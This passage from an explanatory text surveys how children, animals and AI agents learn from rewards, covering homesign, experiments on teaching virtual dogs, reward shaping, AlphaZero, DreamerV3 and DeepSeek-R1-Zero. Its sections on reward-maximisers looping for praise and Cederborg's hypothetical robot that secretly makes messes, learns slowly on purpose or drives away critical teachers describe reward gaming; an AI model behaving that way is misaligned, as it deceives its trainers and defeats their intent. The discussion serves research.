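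Food doesn't explain all of this. In a separate study of Romanian children adopted in Britain, those who had spent more than six months in an institution tended to do worse even if they had arrived at a normal weight. But foster care includes talk, affection, play and somebody who responds to the child, and the experiment can't show which of these helped. Staff in the institutions fed, washed and scolded the children, so the children didn't lack rewards and punishments, although few of these depended on what a particular child had just done.

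### Deaf children who invent signs

Most deaf children have hearing parents. If the parents don't sign and the child can't make out speech, the child may grow up with love, food and approval but no language. These cases are the closest thing we have to an experiment that removes only language from a child's upbringing.

These children invent gestures without being taught, and combine them in regular ways. Researchers call these gestures *homesign*. Susan Goldin-Meadow, who has studied homesign in the United States and Taiwan for decades, found that children in both places tended to put the gesture for the thing acted on before the gesture for the action, as in "apple eat". Their gestures were more like those of homesigners in the other country than those of their own mothers, who used simpler strings without a consistent order.

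Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander also checked whether the parents had produced this order by rewarding it. Mothers were as likely to respond well to gestures in the wrong order as to gestures in the usual order. This matches Brown and Hanlon's result, but these children also had no correct sentences to imitate. Neither rewards nor examples explain the order of their gestures, so some of it must come from the children.

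Homesign has limits, though. Elizabet Spaepen and her colleagues (2011) studied four adult homesigners in Nicaragua who had jobs, handled money and lived among people who count. They held up fingers to communicate numbers, but above three they were only approximately right and couldn't reliably put out as many objects as someone else had. Living in a society that rewards exact counting hadn't been enough to teach them to do it, which fits Vygotsky's idea that people need some signs for thinking as well as for talking.

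When Nicaragua opened new schools for the deaf in Managua in the late 1970s, homesigners met each other in large numbers for the first time. The teachers had little success teaching them to lip-read Spanish. But in the playground and on the bus, the children pooled their gestures, and each group of younger children made the result more systematic. Within a couple of decades they had created a full language, Nicaraguan Sign Language.

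Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas used the history of Nicaraguan Sign Language to study how people understand each other's minds. In one *false-belief test*, a boy puts a toy under a bed and leaves, and another child moves it. By about age five, most hearing children correctly predict that the boy will look under the bed when he comes back. Pyers and Senghas gave a version with pictures and very little language to adults who had learned the early form of the sign language, and to signers about ten years younger who had learned a richer form. The older group did much worse, despite having more years of experience with people. Two years later, several of them were using more signs for thinking and knowing, and they did better on the test.

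The study had only eighteen people, and those who learned the new signs had also spent more time talking with other deaf people. Deaf children whose parents are fluent signers pass these tests at about the usual age, whereas those with hearing parents often pass them years late, so deafness itself doesn't cause the delay.

People without a language can still think. In the 1970s, the interpreter Susan Schaller met a deaf man of 27 in Los Angeles, whom she called Ildefonso, who didn't know that things had names. He had still managed to travel from Mexico and find work. Adults who lose most of their language after a stroke can often still do arithmetic, and Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal (2000) described one who passed false-belief tests. He had known a language for most of his life, so his case shows that people can reason about beliefs without using grammar at the time, but not that they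 could learn to do so without it.

Language's contribution to children's goals is harder to determine. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that people can't reliably come to share complicated values without language. He points out that every generation raises beings of human intelligence whom it can't fully control, and passes on its norms largely by talking to them. Watching what people do is a poor substitute for asking about their aims, because many different aims could explain the same behaviour and asking is much quicker. Homesigners are an obvious test, since their families have to pass on norms through gestures, example and approval. Many homesigners grow up to work and help at home, which suggests that these methods can achieve a lot. LaCroix accepts that simple signals are enough for simple values, though, and researchers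 have tested homesigners' values much less closely than their grammar and counting.

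## Experiments on people teaching with rewards and punishments

Parents pass on norms by praising and scolding as well as by talking. A child can interpret a reward in two ways. A boy who gets a sweet for using the toilet may treat it as an incentive and conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get sweets, or he may treat it as a sign from his parents that using the toilet is the right thing to do.

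*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. This matters in practice because feedback that clearly communicates what the teacher wants can still create very bad incentives.

### Two kinds of learner

A *reward-maximiser* treats the teacher's feedback as reward and tries to get as much of it as possible. It values an action a in a situation s at

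Q(s, a) = f + γf′ + γ²f″ + …

Here f is the feedback for this action, f′ and f″ are the feedback for the next two actions if the learner chooses them to maximize its total discounted feedback, and γ discounts later feedback as before. The learner picks the action with the highest Q.

A *sign-reader* treats each piece of feedback as evidence about which policy the teacher wants. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs:

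P(π | history) ∝ P(π) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π) × …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and π is a policy that might be the teacher's target. P(π) is the probability the learner gave to π being the target before any feedback. Each of the other terms is the probability that the teacher would respond to that action in that way if π were the target.

Suppose a dog can go up or right and has no idea which is correct. In the version of the model that Ho and colleagues used, full praise for a move is about seven times as likely if the move is correct as if it is wrong. After receiving full praise once for going up, the dog is 88% sure that up is correct, and after the second time it is 98% sure. If the teacher does nothing, the dog's beliefs stay the same, because the teacher is equally likely to do nothing whether the move is correct or wrong.

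### A dog that never goes home

Ho and colleagues used a three-by-three garden of tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left, and the house is at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles are flowerbeds that the dog must stay out of, so the correct route is up, up, right, right.

Suppose a teacher gives +1 for each correct step, including leaving the flowerbeds, and −1 for each wrong one. The table shows the value of three routes, measured from the start, to a reward-maximiser with γ = 0.9.

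| Route | Feedback | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Straight home | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 3.44 |
| Long loop: up, up, right, down, down, left, repeated for ever | +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1, and so on | 4.09 |
| Short loop: up, then up, right, down, left, with those four repeated for ever | +1, then +1, +1, −1, +1, and so on | 5.76 |

Both loops are worth more than going home. When the dog is next to the house, going in earns 1 and ends the game, while another trip round the short loop, plus all the trips after it, is worth 4.18. So the maximiser always turns back. A loop that returns to its start with a net gain of reward is called a *positive reward cycle*. A sign-reader given the same feedback infers the correct move on each tile and goes home.

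The short loop is worth more than going home only if the teacher praises the dog for stepping left out of the middle flowerbed. A stricter teacher might treat that step as a mistake, since going up is the quicker way home from there. The short loop would then be worth only 1.94, but the long loop would still be worth more than going home.

The maximiser fails because of what it does with the feedback. Turing's point about how little information rewards carry doesn't explain this failure, because the grid has 2,592 possible policies and picking out one takes about 11.3 bits, which a teacher can supply in a few days of training.

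An impatient maximiser would do better. If γ were 0.7, going home would be worth 2.53 and the short loop only 2.43.

### How to remove the loops

Engineers had already run into such loops. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles.

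*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced well-known bugs of this kind to rewards that don't come from a *potential*. A potential gives each situation a score, and the teacher rewards the learner for the change in score. On the dog's grid, the start could score 0, the next three path tiles 1, 2 and 3, the house 4 and every flowerbed 0. Each correct step still earns +1, but stepping off the tile next to the house into the flowerbeds now earns −3. The short loop earns +1, +1, −3 and +1, which adds up to zero. Every other loop also adds up to zero, because the dog finishes with the score it started with.

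This example ignores the discount. With a discount, the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the potential, as the lecture notes *Inverse RL* set out. A teacher normally adds these rewards to a separate reward for the task itself, such as a biscuit at the house. The theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* is that adding them never changes which policy is best. Any other kind of added reward might change it, unless the teacher knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem to the full set of changes to a reward function that leave the best policies as they were.

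Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no extra rewards but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. So a teacher who safely rewards intermediate steps is passing on a guess about how promising each situation is. This is close to using rewards as signs, except that the teacher has to get the sizes right. In the example, the penalty for stepping into the flowerbeds is 3 from one tile and 1 from another, and few people could work out such differences while training a moving dog.

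### What people do with virtual dogs

To find out what people do instead, Ho and colleagues recruited participants online and could use the results from 39 of them. Each participant trained a "school" of 24 virtual dogs to reach the house by the path. Each dog made one move, and the 24 moves covered every possible step on the grid. After each move, the participant set a slider anywhere from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with marks in between for a scolding, no response and praise.

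A scolding and some praise might not cancel out for a dog, so the researchers also asked each teacher which mixtures of punishments and rewards a dog would prefer to getting nothing, and used the answers to judge loops through the flowerbeds. On this test, 36 of the 39 teachers produced at least one positive reward cycle. If a shock counts as −1 and treats as +1, a dog going once round the long loop would have earned +1.20 on average (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.61), compared with +2 from the imaginary teacher in the table.

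The teachers differed in how they used rewards as signs. Fifteen mostly rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another sixteen rewarded any step onto the path, even a step backwards, and punished any step into the flowerbeds, so their dogs could earn treats just by pacing up and down. Neither hypothesis predicted this. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the whole route. The result still counts against the view that people set up good incentives, but is weaker evidence that people use each reward to mean "correct move".

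People may think of shocks and biscuits as incentives and of scoldings and praise as messages. If so, a scale that mixes them would confuse the result, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 80 people. Half had a scale of shock, tap, rub and biscuit, and the other half had only scoldings and praise. Almost the same number in each group produced a positive reward cycle, 36 of 40 in the first and 35 of 40 in the second.

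Real teachers also change their feedback as the pupil improves, and might remove the loops later. In the next experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight "days". The dog ignored their feedback and followed a script in which it steadily improved, but all of them thought they had trained it fairly well. On the last day it suddenly walked the long loop, and their feedback still totaled +0.67.

The total reward for walking the loop shrank with more practice. When 41 other people saw the dog do the task perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop, the average total was +0.19, which was not distinguishable from zero. They had gradually reduced their praise for correct steps but had not stopped it. This could mean that people eventually fix their incentives, or just that they praise a dog less for something it always does.

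### Teaching learners that respond

The scripted dog never exploited people's feedback. In three further studies, each with 180 people, Ho and colleagues used programs that learned from the feedback as it arrived. Some were sign-readers and others were maximisers. Some of the maximisers learned habits by trial and error, while others had a map of the grid and could plan ahead.

The researchers first simulated teachers to check that the task was possible. A simulated teacher who gave a large reward for entering the house, and punished the learner for stepping into the flowerbeds or walking backwards, could train every type of program, including the sign-readers. A simulated teacher who also rewarded each correct step succeeded mainly with sign-readers.

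Human teachers got results like those of the second simulated teacher. By the end, all the programs had learned to stay on the path, but only the sign-readers consistently went into the house. The maximisers stayed outside and collected praise. The teachers did worst with the maximisers that could plan, because these were best at finding the loops. The teachers did not reduce their praise for the maximisers any more than for the sign-readers, and in one study they gave the planners slightly more praise.

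The results were similar when the learner was a dog that sometimes moved at random, a dog that never did, and a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without tracking mud onto the carpet. The participants always knew that the learner was virtual. They also had only ten short days to notice what was going wrong, and a professional dog trainer might have noticed sooner.

The programs had no motives except the teacher's feedback, either. A real dog gets tired, and may want to go indoors anyway.

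Ho and colleagues point out that people successfully train dogs and children, and suggest that both probably interpret feedback as signs. This is possible, but a dog that wanted only treats would also go home if it were too impatient to plan a long loop. The experiments provide strong evidence about how untrained people teach this kind of task, but much weaker evidence about how anyone learns.

### Why praise works after it stops

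The effect of praise on learners depends partly on what they infer from it. Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others found in experiments that praise can make people think less of their own ability, and criticism can make them think more of it, if they believe the teacher knows how good they are. A pupil may reason that a teacher who praises an easy answer didn't expect much. Research on motivation similarly finds that rewards tend to make people less interested in an activity when the rewards feel controlling, and more interested when they indicate that the person is good at it.

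In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one. These expectations may differ from what works.

In 2017 Ho and colleagues had used the idea of rewards as signs to explain why the effects of praise can last. A father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to get the praise, she should stop when he leaves the room for good, like the rat whose lever no longer delivers pellets. Many children don't stop. Ho and colleagues describe two ways in which this could happen:

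- *She adopts her father's estimate of value.* She takes the praise to mean that sharing leads to something good, such as lasting friendships, even though she doesn't know what it is yet. When he stops praising her, she has no reason to change her mind.
- *She adopts what her father finds rewarding.* She comes to enjoy sharing for its own sake, which psychologists call *internalisation*. She may then look for new ways to share that he never praised.

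A girl who shares because she expects to make friends has learned a means to goals she already had, and she may stop if no friends appear. A girl who enjoys sharing has acquired a goal from her father, and she will carry on even without making friends.

Ho and colleagues argue that adopting the likes and dislikes of healthy, successful people can be beneficial, even though it seems risky for an animal whose inborn rewards keep it alive. For example, a child might benefit from liking the avocados that thriving adults enjoy before she knows whether avocados are good for her.

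Several findings fit this account. In a study by Lucy Cooke and her colleagues (2011), children got stickers or praise for tasting a vegetable they disliked. Three months after the rewards ended, they were still eating more of it than children who had been offered tastes without a reward. In another study, boys aged eight to eleven learned through praise or scolding whether to donate their winnings, and they still acted on what they had learned two weeks later.

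But the vegetable study has a simpler explanation. The rewards may have persuaded the children to eat more of the vegetable, and eating it may have given them a taste for it, without their having to work out what the adult thought. Observations of mothers and children are a little more specific. Children are more likely to keep following a rule when alone if their mothers used mild, occasional feedback than if the children needed constant rewards and punishments. This would be expected if a few signs are enough, although easy-going children may just need less scolding.

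### Why animals rarely teach this way

The same account would also explain why other animals seldom use rewards or punishments to teach each other. A young animal bitten by its mother has the same problem as Garcia's ill rats, because it can't tell from the bite which of its recent actions she objected to. A human child can narrow this down by considering what its mother is likely to want. If an animal can't do that, its parent would need many repetitions to teach it anything this way, and evolution would be unlikely to favour the effort.

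Biologists in the 1990s expected to find many examples of animals teaching with rewards and punishments, but few have turned up, according to a review by Ho and colleagues. Meerkats give their pups dead or disabled scorpions to practise on, which makes the practice safe but does not reward the pup for getting it right. Macaque mothers pucker their lips at infants, apparently to encourage them to walk, but the infants who got this encouragement walked significantly more in only one of the twelve weeks observed. The best example is cowbird courtship, in which the female answers some songs with a stroke of her wing and the male then sings those songs more often.

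Ho and colleagues accept that researchers may have missed examples that are hard to detect. Examples may also be rare partly because giving a reward often means giving up food, and a punishment can start a fight.

Their account implies that a trained animal and a praised child may be learning in quite different ways, even if both get the same reward. On their account, the child is already trying to find out what the adult means, which would also help explain why children can learn so quickly from a demonstration or from the signals in natural pedagogy.

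### Machines that people train by hand

Computer scientists have met the same problem whenever they let people reward a program directly. An early example was Cobot, which Charles Isbell and his colleagues described in 2001. Cobot could start conversations or introduce people to each other in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world. Over five months, 254 users gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments, and it learned what some of them liked. But people often stopped giving feedback once a program behaved well. A program that maximises reward may then unlearn the good behaviour, because it no longer brings rewards.

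Later programs interpret the feedback differently. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, which learns to predict how much praise each action will get and takes the action with the highest prediction. It ignores any praise that later actions might get, so it can't learn to go in a loop to collect more. On the dog's grid, with the teacher from the table, it would walk straight home, since only one move from each path tile earns +1. But it would have trouble with the sixteen people who praised every step onto the path, because it would predict equal praise for going forwards and backwards. A learner that ignores later praise also can't use praise in one place to work out what to do several steps earlier.

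*Policy Shaping*, which Shane Griffith and his colleagues proposed in 2013, treats each press of a button as a vote on whether the action was correct. If a teacher gives the right verdict with probability C, and an action has received Δ more approvals than disapprovals, the probability that it is correct is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If a teacher is right 80% of the time and an action has received two more approvals than disapprovals, the program calculates a 94% chance that the action is correct. A very critical teacher doesn't hinder this program, because it uses disapproval only as information about what to avoid.

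COACH, which James MacGlashan and colleagues presented in 2017, is based on the finding that people judge an action against what the learner usually does. In their experiment, people gave a virtual dog more credit for a mediocre route if it had done worse before. COACH therefore treats feedback as a measure of *advantage*, or how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour in the same situation. Once the learner always takes the right action, that action is no better than usual, so its advantage is zero. A teacher can then stop praising it without undoing the training. This fits how people praised the scripted dog less as it improved.

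A trainer's silence can be hard to interpret. Robert Loftin and his colleagues found that some trainers mostly reward correct actions and say nothing about mistakes, so their silence means "wrong". Others mostly punish mistakes and say nothing about correct actions, so their silence means "right". The researchers' program works out which sort of trainer it has, so it can learn from silence too.

People can teach programs a fair amount with rewards and punishments. In 2018 Garrett Warnell and his colleagues combined TAMER with a deep neural network and trained a program to beat human players at the Atari game Bowling, using only 15 minutes of human feedback. But this is still a narrow skill, and a person had to watch throughout the training.

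Cederborg (2017), in *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers*, suggests a way for designers to find out which kind of learner they want. Suppose a robot secretly makes a mess so that it can earn praise for cleaning it up. Designers who wanted a robot that collects praise should be pleased. If they are annoyed instead, they wanted the robot to do what its teacher wants, and were wrong to tell it to maximise praise. The same test applies to a robot that learns slowly on purpose because its teacher stops praising it once it has learned, or one that drives away a critical teacher by being unpleasant.

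In the dog's garden, too, the loops arise because the teacher rewards steps that matter only for getting home. A learner that reads the feedback as a sign avoids that mistake, but it then depends on its assumptions about the teacher. Cederborg notes that neither of the models in the dog experiments captured everything people did with the buttons, and a button is about the simplest signal a teacher could use. A program that learned from smiles and frowns would have to work out much more, including whether a smile was a response to anything it had done.

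## Artificial agents trained by reward without human examples

Researchers who want to know how much a program can learn from reward usually use computer games, because a game that keeps its own score can give millions of rewards overnight, far more than a person could give by hand. Programs that learn this way, with no human examples to copy, are the most direct test of reading 2, in which reward is the only training objective but the surroundings may contain anything.

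### A steady supply of winnable games

A beginner who plays chess only against a grandmaster loses every game and learns almost nothing from the results. *Self-play* avoids this problem by having the program play against itself, so its opponent is always about as good as it is. Wins and losses stay roughly balanced, and the games get harder only as fast as the program improves.

AlphaZero is the best-known example. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that it started with random moves and overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours. After nine hours of training, it played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 and drawing the rest. During training, it independently discovered the twelve openings that human players use most. This supports the idea that an agent can pick up knowledge it isn't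 directly rewarded for.

The result of a game carries at most 1.6 bits, so AlphaZero needed another source of information. Before each move in training, it simulated 800 continuations, concentrating on moves that its network rated highly or that it had not yet tried much. Training then adjusted the network to make this quantity small (leaving out a term that keeps the network's parameters from growing too large):

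(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

Here z is the final result, v is the network's prediction of it, πₐ is the share of the search that went to move a, and pₐ is the probability the network gave that move before searching. The first part trains the network to judge positions. The second trains it to predict, without searching, the search results from 800 simulations. Better predictions improve the next search, which gives the network better moves to learn from, so AlphaZero in effect produces its own labelled examples.

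The program could learn without human examples only because its designers gave it the rules of the game, which served as a perfect simulator. It could work out the position after any sequence of moves and try bad moves without consequences. The rules also determined when a game was over and who had won. The designers matched the network to the grid of the board and ruled out illegal moves. Hardly any tasks outside games offer all of these advantages. For example, nobody has a perfect simulator of a job interview or an agreed way to score one.

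AlphaZero also needed 44 million games of chess, about 200 times as many as a person would play at ten games a day for sixty years. The same learning method worked for other games, but each game required training a new network from scratch. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

Another weakness of self-play is that the program only meets opponents that play as it does. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues (2022) trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned mainly by self-play. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although ordinary amateurs could beat their program. It let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger that KataGo failed to detect. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned this strategy and won 14 games out of 15.

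### Diamonds in Minecraft

Unlike chess, Minecraft puts the player in a new, randomly generated landscape each game, and they see only what is visible from where they stand. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a table and a wooden pickaxe, dig stone for a better pickaxe, find and smelt iron for an iron one, and dig deep underground. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions, according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025).

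DreamerV3 was the first program to obtain a diamond in Minecraft without human data or a special sequence of lessons. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues introduced it in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), and the work appeared in *Nature* in 2025. In each game, DreamerV3 got one point the first time it obtained each of twelve items, from a log to the diamond.

These intermediate rewards matter a great deal because DreamerV3 discounts rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step, so a reward 24,000 steps away shrinks to less than 10⁻³¹ of its original size. Even if the agent had found a diamond by chance, a reward for the diamond alone would have given it no usable incentive to pick up its first log. The twelve rewards are a form of shaping that encodes a person's knowledge of the route. The researchers also made blocks easier to break and replaced the game's crafting menus with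 single actions.

DreamerV3 learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next. The model compresses each image into a code, predicts the next code from the agent's action, and learns to rebuild the image from the code. A second network estimates future reward, and a third chooses actions. Both train on sequences of about 15 steps generated by the world model, so the agent gets far more practice than it could from the game alone.

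Hafner and colleagues blocked DreamerV3's learning signals one at a time on 14 tasks. Its performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct what it saw, and less on using rewards and values to shape its internal representations. Most of its knowledge of its surroundings therefore seems to come from prediction, while reward determines what it does with that knowledge. Tolman held a similar view of his rats. Under a strict version of reading 2, this isn't a success, because reward was not the only objective. The 2021 hypothesis that reward is enough allows a learner to train itself to predict, but here the designers added the prediction objective.

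All ten copies of DreamerV3 found at least one diamond in Minecraft within 100 million steps. At 20 steps a second, that is 58 days of continuous play, though the paper gives a figure of about 100 days. Even at the end of training, they got a diamond in only 0.4% of games. A person who already knows how to play needs 20 minutes, but the comparison is unfair because DreamerV3 started without knowing what a tree looks like. A human beginner would probably get help from a friend, and would be unlikely to need 58 days.

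The next version, Dreamer 4, is a stronger program but not a stronger test of reading 2, because it learned to get diamonds from a fixed set of recorded human play, without practising in the game itself. Its developers point out that running a half-trained program on a physical robot is often impractical, because somebody has to keep the robot safe, reset the scene and provide the rewards.

### Learning to learn new tasks

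Human intelligence is partly the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks, which neither AlphaZero nor DreamerV3 was built to do. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained an agent, AdA, to do this in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). AdA acts in a simulated 3D world that can generate more than 10⁴⁰ different tasks. In a typical task, it has to produce a certain object by bringing others together, without knowing which combinations work. A yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube, while the wrong pair might vanish and ruin the attempt.

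AdA gets several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and remembers the earlier ones. During training, reward changes the network's parameters. In the tests the parameters stay fixed, so any improvement from one attempt to the next must come from what AdA remembers. Reward has therefore trained AdA to learn from its attempts without further changes to its parameters.

Most random tasks are too hard or too easy to teach the agent anything, so the team had a program pick tasks at the edge of AdA's ability. This matched the difficulty to the agent's skill, as an equal opponent does in self-play. Agents trained on randomly chosen tasks did much worse.

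On 30 new hand-designed tasks, AdA improved over its attempts about as quickly as human players did. This is impressive, but "human timescale" describes only the few minutes AdA spent adapting to a new task. It had already trained for 100 billion steps, or more than a century of game time. By comparison, a twenty-year-old has been awake for about 13 years. The new tasks also used the same kinds of objects and rules as the training tasks. In one task that people could solve and AdA couldn't, the player had to use one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in AdA's world.

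Each task's goal was written in a simple artificial code, so AdA also had to learn from reward what the code meant, like the sliding-puzzle program and its coach. When the team trained a version of AdA on cooperative tasks, pairs of agents began to divide up the work, although they were rewarded only for finishing the task.

### Curiosity as a reward

In all these systems, the designers made sure rewards were never too far away. An agent can sometimes learn without that help if it is rewarded for discovering something new. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb down ladders, jump over a skull and fetch a key before scoring anything. A typical human gamer scores 4,753 points. In the comparison by Hafner and colleagues, DreamerV3 scored 1,852 and DeepMind's MuZero, which isn't given the rules but learns to predict well enough to plan, scored zero. A program by Yuri Burda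 and his colleagues had already beaten the average human score in 2018, without demonstrations, by using a bonus for reaching screens that looked unfamiliar.

Curiosity of this kind is an inborn reward. Like hunger, it doesn't depend on anyone handing out treats, and it can go wrong. Burda's group also found that an agent rewarded for seeing unpredictable things explored a maze much more slowly when the maze contained a television showing random pictures. A better reward depends on how much the agent learns from what it sees, since a random picture may be surprising without containing any information about the maze.

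Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, used such a reward to teach commands to a simulated robot shaped like a small truck with a crane. The robot's total reward combined rewards for carrying out the command, for how much each observation changed its estimate of the state of the world, and for varying its movements. The second reward pushes the robot to seek out things it can't yet predict. As its world model learns to predict them, this reward shrinks and the robot moves on to other things.

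The 180 possible commands each combined one of six verbs, six colours and five shapes, as in "push left the red cone". The robots trained on 60 of them and were then tested on the other 120.

| Training | Success on commands the robots had not practised |
|---|---|
| With curiosity | 85.1% |
| Without curiosity | 41% |
| Without curiosity, twice as much training | 80.8% |
| With curiosity, but only 48 possible commands | 29% |

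Curiosity made learning about twice as fast, but the robots could eventually do nearly as well without it. Vocabulary size mattered more. With few words, a robot can succeed by memorising whole commands, whereas a larger vocabulary seems to make it worth learning what each word contributes.

In another test, Tinker and colleagues swapped the meanings of two commands. Nine of the ten robots first got the swapped commands right, then got worse at them as they learned the general pattern, and later improved again. Children do something similar when they say "went", then "goed", then "went" again.

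The robots got all their words from a tutor, though, not from reward. Whenever a robot did something that matched any command, even the wrong one, the tutor named what it had done. The robots with the most curiosity also got a reward for hearing names they hadn't expected. Curiosity helped the robots learn from this instruction, but they still needed about 60,000 trials, which would take more than three years for a child who got 50 such requests a day.

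### Copying because it pays

"Reward Is Enough" (2021) predicted that agents would learn to imitate if imitation brought reward. Kamal Ndousse and his colleagues tested this the same year with agents that had to visit several places on a grid in the right order and lost points for mistakes. Experts who knew the order moved around the same grid, so the easiest solution was to follow them. Ordinary reinforcement learners mostly didn't, but they began to when the researchers also trained them to predict what they would see next. Those agents learned skills that agents training alone did not, and when they moved to an unfamiliar grid, they could take cues from the experts there.

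In 2023, a DeepMind group led by Avishkar Bhoopchand trained agents to visit coloured spheres in a hilly 3D landscape in an order they weren't told. A scripted expert visited the spheres in the right order but sometimes disappeared partway through. The agents could earn reward by following the expert while it was there and by repeating its route from memory after it had gone. After training, they could watch a human player in a new landscape and repeat the route once the person had left, although they had never trained with people.

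So reward can produce imitation without examples of it. But the agents copied only where the expert went, in a world where following was nearly always right. They did not have to work out which of the expert's actions mattered, as a child learning to use a tool does. Reward gave the agents in both experiments a reason to copy, but they also needed prediction to notice whom to copy. Bhoopchand's agents needed a training signal for predicting where the other player was, along with other help.

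### Inventing a code

Agents can also invent signs. Suppose a speaker sees a red or a green light and sends either A or B. A listener, who can't see the light, presses a red or a green button, and both get a reward if the button matches the light. If the speaker happens to send A a little more often for red, and the listener happens to press red a little more often after A, rewards strengthen both habits until A means red.

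This can also fail. If the speaker sends A whatever it sees, the listener gains nothing by attending to the signal. As long as the listener ignores it, the speaker gains nothing by sending B, so neither has any reason to change.

Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, gave agents a harder communication task. The speaker sees examples of a rule for changing a coloured grid, such as "rotate it, then swap two colours", and sends eight symbols from an invented alphabet of 32. The listener sees only these symbols and a new grid, and has to apply the rule. Capone tested the agents on three-step rules that had never appeared in training in any form.

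| How the speaker learned | New rules applied perfectly |
|---|---|
| Reward, starting with one-step rules | 15.8% |
| Reward, with all rules mixed from the start | 2.3% |
| Reward, all rules mixed, plus pressure to make messages depend on the examples | 15.0% |
| Detailed corrections passed back from the listener | 19.1% |

In the second row, the speaker had fallen into the trap of sending almost the same message for everything. Starting with simple rules prevented this, because a constant message does badly when there are only a few dozen equally common things to say. A different set of rules never led to the trap, and Capone could not find a way to predict which sets would lead to it.

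The successful codes did convey the rules. When the listener got a message meant for another rule, it almost never produced the right grid, and a new listener could learn the code from the speaker's messages. But only the speaker learned from reward, while the listener was trained on the correct answers. The part of the speaker that interprets the examples was trained separately, and without that training the reward-trained code worked for only 1.7% of new rules.

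These codes are also very different from language. A message for a two-step rule contained the usual message for one of its steps only 4% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance, so the symbols didn't function much like words. Eight symbols from an alphabet of 32 allow about a trillion messages, but when Capone trained speakers on 239 families of visual puzzles, they used only about 50 of them. Longer messages and a larger alphabet didn't help. In earlier experiments, reported in 2019, Rahma Chaabouni and her colleagues found that agents tended to use their longest messages for the most common things, whereas human languages tend to have short words for them.

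Invented codes may help agents less than a language that people give them. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, taught teams of agents a tiny language for describing what they saw, with phrases such as "prey to the north". These teams did better on five cooperative tasks than teams that invented their own codes. When the researchers mixed agents from different teams, those with invented codes did clearly worse than before because each team had its own code. Those with a shared language lost less. Agents that learned the language but could not send messages still beat agents that had never learned it, which suggests that the words helped them see what mattered.

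The comparison somewhat favours the taught language, because the researchers designed it to mention only what was useful for each task. But every human community does something similar by giving its children words for the distinctions it finds useful. The deaf children in Managua had no such words and built a full language within decades, but nothing comparable has emerged among artificial agents that learn from reward.

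### Why none of these agents is broadly intelligent

As of October 2026, no published agent trained without human data has anything like the breadth of a human mind. Training by reward has produced superhuman players of board games, agents that adapt quickly within one family of tasks, and simple kinds of imitation and signalling. The systems that can discuss law, write software and plan a holiday all began by learning from human text.

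This doesn't refute the hypothesis that reward is enough. Precup's point about poor environments applies here too, since no reward in AdA's world depended on holding a conversation. The failure may also reflect where researchers have spent their money, because starting from human text is a much cheaper way to get a useful product. But the experiments give little reason to expect that more reward alone would produce breadth. The agents that did best had a training signal besides reward, tasks selected for the right difficulty, or both.

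The obvious next step would be to put a reward-trained agent among people who already talk. A million people could supply conversation equal to AdA's century of experience if each talked with the agent for an hour. Persuading them would be hard, because the agent would begin by uttering random syllables. Parents gladly talk with babies at that stage, but they have inborn rewards for doing so.

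## Language models: reward added to learning from text

Developers of language models avoid the babbling stage by first training models on text that people have already written. They add rewards afterwards, as in reading 3, although Han and colleagues would like to reverse the order. Such models can't show what reward would achieve from scratch. But researchers can measure what the rewards added by testing a model before and after it gets them, which nobody can do with a child.

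### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1-Zero, a model that became very good at maths and programming through rewards, with no worked solutions to copy at that stage. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the researchers began with a *base model*, which is a model that has finished pretraining and had no further training. They told it to write out its reasoning before giving an answer, and then repeated these steps:

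1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For programming problems, it runs the code on test cases. There is a further reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places.
3. For each answer, the program calculates A = (r − m)/s, where r is the answer's reward, m is the average reward of the 16 answers and s is their standard deviation.
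4. Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, with limits on how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour.

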